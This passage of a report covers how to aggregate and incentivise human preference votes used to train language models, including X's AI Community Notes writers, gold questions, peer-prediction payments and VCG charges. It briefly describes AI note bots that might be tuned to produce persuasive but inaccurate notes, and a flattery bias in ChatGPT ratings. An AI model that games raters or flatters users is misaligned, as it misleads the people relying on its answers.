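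X has put part of the plan into practice. In 2025 it launched a pilot in which outside developers run AI note writers. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes the company as saying that the bots "must earn the ability to write notes", and Analytics India Magazine reports that they cannot rate other writers' notes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that X later began testing notes that AI drafts at a contributor's request.

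*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the US think tank R Street, reports that 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters judged 18.0% of these AI notes helpful enough for X to display, more than double the rate for notes by people. The AI notes were not necessarily more accurate, because the score measures what raters find helpful and the bots may have picked easier posts. Columbia Journalism Review found factual errors in several AI notes, including one that said Donald Trump's presidency ended in 2021, overlooking his second term. In the cases it describes, human raters kept the notes from appearing.

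None of these accounts describes a writing model trained on the ratings. But a developer whose bot has to earn the right to write notes has a reason to tune it to what raters like, so the bot could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes even without reinforcement learning.

### What each rule needs and whom it may silence

| Rule | What the operator needs | What it limits | Whose views may lose influence |
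|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Many labels from each identified person | One person's gain from misreporting | Minorities with strong preferences |
| Reweighted Bradley-Terry | Only the pooled votes | The largest gains from copies of weak models | People who prefer low-ranked models |
| Community Notes scoring | Each rater's history, and many ratings of each note | One camp's power to promote its own notes | People whose accurate notes another camp rejects |
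| Community Notes scoring with ρ | The same, with more ratings per person | The influence of random or purely partisan raters | Experts who disagree with other raters |

The suitable rule depends partly on how people disagree. In the admissions chatbot example, a minority badly needed information about the Pell Grant that most customers disliked reading. A median would reflect the majority's preference. The Community Notes formula would give a low quality score both to answers that dwell on the grant and to answers that omit it, since each pleases only one group. It would give a higher score to an answer both groups could accept, such as one that mentions the grant briefly, if someone had written one.

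The formula would be difficult to apply to reward model data. Many people rate the same note, but an arena response usually gets a single vote, so a developer would have to predict how other kinds of voters would have rated it. No one has yet published a test of these rules in which a reward model was trained on public votes.

Fake accounts are a problem for any rule that treats each account as one person. Someone who controls six of eleven accounts decides the median. Li and colleagues recommend checking that each account belongs to a different human, limiting each account's influence, and looking for accounts that act together. They note that Community Notes systems already use such measures. Arenas that let people vote without registering would have to give up some of that openness to do the same.

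## Rewarding contributors for honest effort

Aggregation rules can limit the harm from bad votes, but they don't give contributors a reason to vote carefully. Comparing two long answers can take several minutes, while a random click takes a second and is recorded the same way. A platform cannot see how much effort went into a vote, and it cannot simply pay for correct votes, because most comparisons have no known correct choice.

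### Paying for performance on gold questions

A platform can mix in a few gold questions, which are comparisons whose answers it already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this as a contract between a company and an annotator. In one version of the model, the annotator reads a share θ of the comparisons carefully and labels the rest at random, so 1 − θ is the share of careless votes. The company cannot observe θ, so it pays a base wage plus a bonus if the annotator does well enough on the gold questions.

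Suppose reading a whole batch carefully costs a worker £2 more in effort than clicking through it. A careful worker gets 95% of gold questions right, and a random one gets 50%. Careful work then pays better than random clicking if

bonus × (careful worker's chance of passing − random worker's chance) > cost of the effort

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed | Careful worker passes | Random worker passes | Smallest bonus that works |
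|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 50% | £4.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 25% | £3.07 |
| 10 | 8 | 99% | 5% | £2.14 |

More checks make the bonus cheaper because luck has less effect on who earns it. Liu and colleagues note that a single check would be enough if annotators were indifferent to risk, but most people are not, and would want extra pay for a job in which one mistake costs them £4.44.

Workers can also choose to make a partial effort. Suppose the cost of effort is proportional to the share of comparisons read, and the bonus is £3 for answering at least eight of ten gold questions correctly. After the cost of effort, a worker who reads the whole batch with full care earns an average of 97p, while one who reads 90% of it earns £1.01. With 100 gold questions and the same 80% pass mark, the worker does best by reading about 82% of the batch, because more checks make it safer to aim just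 above the mark.

The company therefore has to raise the pass mark as it adds gold questions, and some workers who do everything it wants will still miss the bonus. Liu and colleagues proved that, under the best contract of this kind, the chance of this happening falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions cuts the chance by slightly more than half. It would fall exponentially if workers did not adjust their effort to the test.

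### Choosing and testing the questions

A good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. If careful people disagree about the answer, failing the question is weak evidence of low effort. If workers can spot the question, they can read that one carefully and click through the others. Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to select the pairs it is most certain about, and suggest that experts check the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, a leading reward model agreed with the label on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth it was most certain about.

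They then recruited 90 annotators on Prolific to pick the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Each annotator earned £1, plus 50p for getting both gold questions right. For half of the annotators, the gold questions contained an instruction to select a particular response, as attention checks in surveys often do. For the other half, the gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons.

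| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions, annotators who passed | Accuracy on other questions, annotators who failed |
|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Like ordinary comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. That difference is small given that each group had only 45 people, who each answered only seven other questions. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris in which rewards based on gold questions made workers more accurate.

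Gold questions do little to catch people who let a chatbot vote for them, since a chatbot will usually get the clearest comparisons right. They are also awkward to use in an arena, where visitors write their own prompts and a prepared question would stand out. An operator could instead occasionally send a visitor's prompt to one good model and one deliberately poor one. The drawback is that the visitor would get one useless answer on a site that people visit for help.

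### Why paying for agreement fails

Peer prediction compares contributors' answers with one another, so it doesn't need known answers. Its simplest form pays two people whenever they make the same choice. Suppose 80% of careful readers prefer response A. Two careful readers then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but two people who always click the first response listed agree every time, so they can earn the most without reading either response.

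Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid this by combining a bonus for agreeing with one person and a penalty for agreeing with another. Each payment involves three responses and three people. The person being paid compares A with B, a second person compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. The payment is

s1 × s2 − s1 × s3

where s1 is +1 if the first person chose A and −1 if they chose B. Similarly, s2 is +1 if C beat B, s3 is +1 if C beat A, and each is −1 otherwise.

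| What the other two people reported | Payment for choosing A | Payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C, and C beats B | +2 | −2 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | −2 | +2 |
| C beats both | 0 | 0 |
| C loses to both | 0 | 0 |

When the other two reports suggest an order for A and B, the first person gains by matching it and loses by contradicting it. If everyone always clicks the first response listed, all three values are +1 and the payment is 1 − 1 = 0. Random clicking also earns zero on average.

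Suppose the three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, and each person is equally likely to compare any two of them. If everyone reports honestly, the average payment is about 0.33 units, so a unit must be worth more than three times the cost of reading a pair. If reading a pair takes a minute and people value their time at £6 an hour, it costs them 10p, and the platform must set the unit above 30p. Chen and colleagues leave the cost of effort out of their model, though they think it could be extended to cover a choice between effort and no effort.

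### What the payment assumes and guarantees

The scheme relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people prefer A to C 60% of the time and C to B 70% of the time, they prefer A to B more than 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Chen and colleagues also assume that people have similar tastes, do not know in advance which response is better, and care only about their payment.

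Under these assumptions, each contributor earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. Other stable patterns of behaviour may exist, but none in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more than honesty. The pattern in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think pays equally well. The proof does not rule out higher earnings for groups whose members follow different strategies, which would take more coordination.

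The guarantee covers reports that depend only on the person's own honest judgement or on chance, not reports that follow a shared rule based on something else. If everyone picks the longer response, their reports always form a consistent order. The payment is 2 units when the third response falls between the other two in length, which happens a third of the time, and zero otherwise. People following this rule earn an average of 0.67 units without reading anything, twice what honest readers earn in the example. People who all copied the same chatbot could profit the same way.

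The scheme can also penalise people who honestly report minority preferences. Chen and colleagues give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want stability and a low price. If the payment of someone in the first group depends on two people in the second, that person might earn more by reporting the second group's preferences.

To test the payments on real preferences, the researchers used complete rankings of ten types of sushi by 249 people. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaged over 100 random draws of items and other people. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A person who answered at random while the others were honest would also have tended to earn less. The main test used women of similar age who mostly grew up in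 the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. The researchers chose this group because its preferences fitted their assumptions better, but they report that the scheme still worked when they relaxed the selection criteria.

Nobody received these payments, so the test shows how the formula treats existing preferences but not how people would respond to it. An arena would also need to change its format, because the method needs three responses to the same prompt and a different person to compare each pair, while an arena usually collects one vote on two responses.

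### Charging groups for their influence

Strategic voters care about the trained model, and might give up some pay to change it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, propose charging people for their effect on the result. In their setting, several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city, share one fine-tuned language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. The provider then trains the language model to maximise

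sum over groups of (size × average reward of the model's responses) − penalty for moving away from the starting model

Without charges, groups have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Suppose one group values concise answers at 1 and detailed answers at 0.6. It can push the model further towards concise answers by reporting 1 and 0. Sun and colleagues proved that a group can always gain from some misreport if it places some value on every response but values some more than others.

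Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, in which all participants pay for the loss they cause the others. A simplified example has three departments, two possible models and no training penalty. The values are in thousands of pounds:

| Department | Value of a concise model | Value of a detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 50 | 0 |
| Legal | 0 | 30 |
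| Research | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **50** | **45** |

The provider trains the concise model. Without Support, Legal and Research would have had a detailed model worth £45,000 to them, so Support pays £45,000 and still gains £5,000 overall. Legal and Research pay nothing because they did not change the result.

If Legal claims a value of 40 instead of 30, the detailed model wins by 55 to 50. Legal then owes the others' net loss, 50 − 15 = 35, for a model worth only 30 to it, so the lie costs Legal £5,000.

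Sun and colleagues proved that with their charges, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. This remains approximately true when the reports contain measurement errors. Their experiments with language models found that some misreports benefited the groups making them when there were no charges, and indicated that the charges encouraged honest reporting.

VCG charges are vulnerable to participants who act together. If Legal and Research both claim a value of 60, the detailed model wins 120 to 50. It would still win 60 to 50 if either dropped out, so neither changes the result alone or pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same on an open website.

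### Weighting labellers by their past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments require complicated billing. They use influence itself as the reward. In their model, the same labellers return in every round, for instance once a week, and estimate the probability that the first response in each pair is better. The system takes a weighted average of their estimates and trains the language model on it. It later learns from customers' experience which response was really preferred, and updates each labeller's weight:

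new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The setting α determines how strongly errors reduce a labeller's weight. Suppose a labeller thinks the first response has a 70% chance of being better. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30, since the labeller is completely wrong three times in ten. For five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A labeller who exaggerates like this in every round would end up with about a third of the weight of an equally knowledgeable honest one.

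Hao and Duan proved that, under their rule, labellers gain the most influence over time by reporting honestly. If the system averages the reports, its total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate labeller by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Under their rule, the excess grows only with the square root of that number, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the average excess per round.

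Hao and Duan also found that a median does not encourage honesty in this setting, although it prevents exaggeration in the earlier example of five people proposing a score. It works in that example because each person wants the result to be close to their own opinion. The labellers, however, want the system to choose their report, so they try to guess where the median will be.

The simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, with no human labellers. On a real service, the update would reward labellers for predicting what customers like. If customers favour flattery, labellers who mark flattering answers down would lose influence. The update would then strengthen the bias that OpenAI observed in ChatGPT's user ratings.

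### Why these rules suit customers better than visitors

A company that provides fine-tuning already knows and bills its customers, who have a lasting interest in the model and can compare a charge with the benefit. A visitor who wants help writing one letter has little reason to accept a charge for voting, and can leave.

Tracking accuracy has a similar problem, since most arena visitors vote only a few times. Under Hao and Duan's formula, every labeller starts with a weight of 1, and weights only fall. If people could join later with the same starting weight, a labeller with a poor record could regain influence by opening a new account. Newcomers would also outweigh accurate labellers who had served for many rounds. A public platform would have to start new accounts at a low weight and let them earn more, but a visitor who votes three times would never earn more.

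### Coins for rating ferries

A platform can also reward people just for taking part. Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*, tested this in an online game where players collected coins on islands and later exchanged them for real money. Players travelled between islands on nine types of ferry with different speeds. Before each trip, they chose between two types and could see other players' average ratings of both. Rating a ferry helped other players but not the rater, much like voting on a new forum post.

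In one half of the game, the researchers paid a bonus for every rating, accurate or not. The share of turns in which players gave a rating rose from 35% to 70%. (UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most to Improve* describes these figures as shares of players, but the paper counts ratings.) About 46% of the players responded to the bonus by rating more often.

Players who responded to the bonus were also better raters. Among players with enough ratings to measure, the ferries' real quality explained an average of 44% of the variation in responders' ratings, compared with 20% for the others. According to UC Davis, people who rated without a reward tended to rate ferries much higher than they deserved. The bonus improved the pooled ratings by bringing in more critical people, but had no significant effect on individual accuracy.

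The pattern also appeared in a plainer version of the game that used levers instead of ferries. The bonus had less effect there, raising the share of turns with a rating from 37% to 51%. The players who responded to it were again the more accurate ones.

Ferries are easier to judge than chatbot answers because a player has just experienced the ferry's speed, so an accurate rating takes hardly any more effort than a careless one. The researchers had also screened out bots and extremely inattentive people. Someone who comes to an arena only for the money might not read the answers at all.

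Paying for accuracy instead of participation can encourage copying if people see one another's answers. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that people who received individual rewards copied visible answers more, which made the group's combined estimate less accurate. Rewarding the group as a whole did not have this effect. A platform that pays for accuracy should therefore hide other people's votes from each contributor until they have voted.

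### When rewards drive out interest

Santy and colleagues expect external rewards to damage data over time by weakening people's own reasons for contributing. They rely partly on a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing, some received one unexpectedly and some received none. Afterwards, the children promised a reward spent less free time drawing than either of the other groups. Judges also rated their pictures slightly lower.

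Rewards can make people less interested in an activity. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their behaviour, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that prizes are the reason to draw. Another is that a reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation. Santy and colleagues argue that data platforms can enter a vicious circle in which contributors lose interest, the platform raises pay and tightens control, and contributors respond by looking for shortcuts. They suggest using small rewards to draw attention to a task, or thanking and compensating people afterwards without having promised anything.

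Santy and colleagues are less critical of badges and points. They mention CommonsenseQA 2.0, which collected questions through a game with scores, competition and levels, and say these features improved participation and data quality. The ESP Game, launched in 2004, collected millions of image labels from people who played for fun. But few such games have lasted, and a platform that needs votes every day gains little from a game that people enjoy for a few weeks.

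Awarding points for popular replies, as on OpenAssistant's leaderboard, can lead contributors to write more without improving their votes.

### Do the two findings conflict?

If rewards crowd out interest, people should contribute less after a reward ends than they would have without it. When the bonus was removed halfway through the ferry game, ratings from players who had responded to it fell from 803 to 276. This drop doesn't establish crowding out, because the researchers had defined these players as the ones who rated more when paid, so their ratings were bound to fall when the pay stopped. A fair test would compare them with similar people who had never received a bonus.

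The accuracy of their ratings did not change significantly after the bonus ended, which is evidence against a rapid loss of quality. However, the experiment covered a single game, and Santy and colleagues are concerned with communities that last for years.

The two studies also involved different people. The children already enjoyed drawing, so a reward could weaken an existing interest. The bonus in the ferry game mainly affected players who had rarely rated anything, and who therefore had less interest to weaken. Both results are compatible with offering small rewards to people who already use a platform but don't vote, and not to enthusiastic volunteers. However, the volunteers may resent seeing others paid for what they do for free.

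Many users of an arena such as compar:IA often read both answers for their own purposes but leave without voting. A small reward might bring in informed votes from these people with little extra effort on their part. But an advertised cash reward would also attract people who have no use for the answers, and their votes could be much worse.

### Where the schemes have been tried

| Scheme | What determines the reward or charge | Where people or researchers tried it |
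|---|---|---|
| Yupp's scratch cards | Giving feedback | A live arena |
| OpenAssistant's points | Completing tasks, and other users' opinion of the work | A live volunteer project |
| Gold questions (Liu and colleagues) | Correct answers to known comparisons | 90 paid annotators |
| Bonus-penalty payment (Chen and colleagues) | Consistency with two other people's reports | Calculations on existing rankings |
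| Charges for influence (Sun and colleagues) | Effect on other groups | Experiments with language models |
| Accuracy weights (Hao and Duan) | Predicting customers' preferences | Simulated labellers |
| Bonus for each rating (Tchernichovski and colleagues) | Giving a rating | An online game |

Only the first two of these ran on live preference platforms, and neither paid people specifically for voting honestly.

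An arena could test a small reward by offering it to a random half of its regular visitors for a month. To measure how carefully people vote, it could show some of them the same pair twice, or occasionally include a comparison with a clearly bad answer. It should keep tracking votes from both groups after the reward ends. If the rewarded group then votes less often or less consistently than the other group, the reward has crowded out some of their interest.
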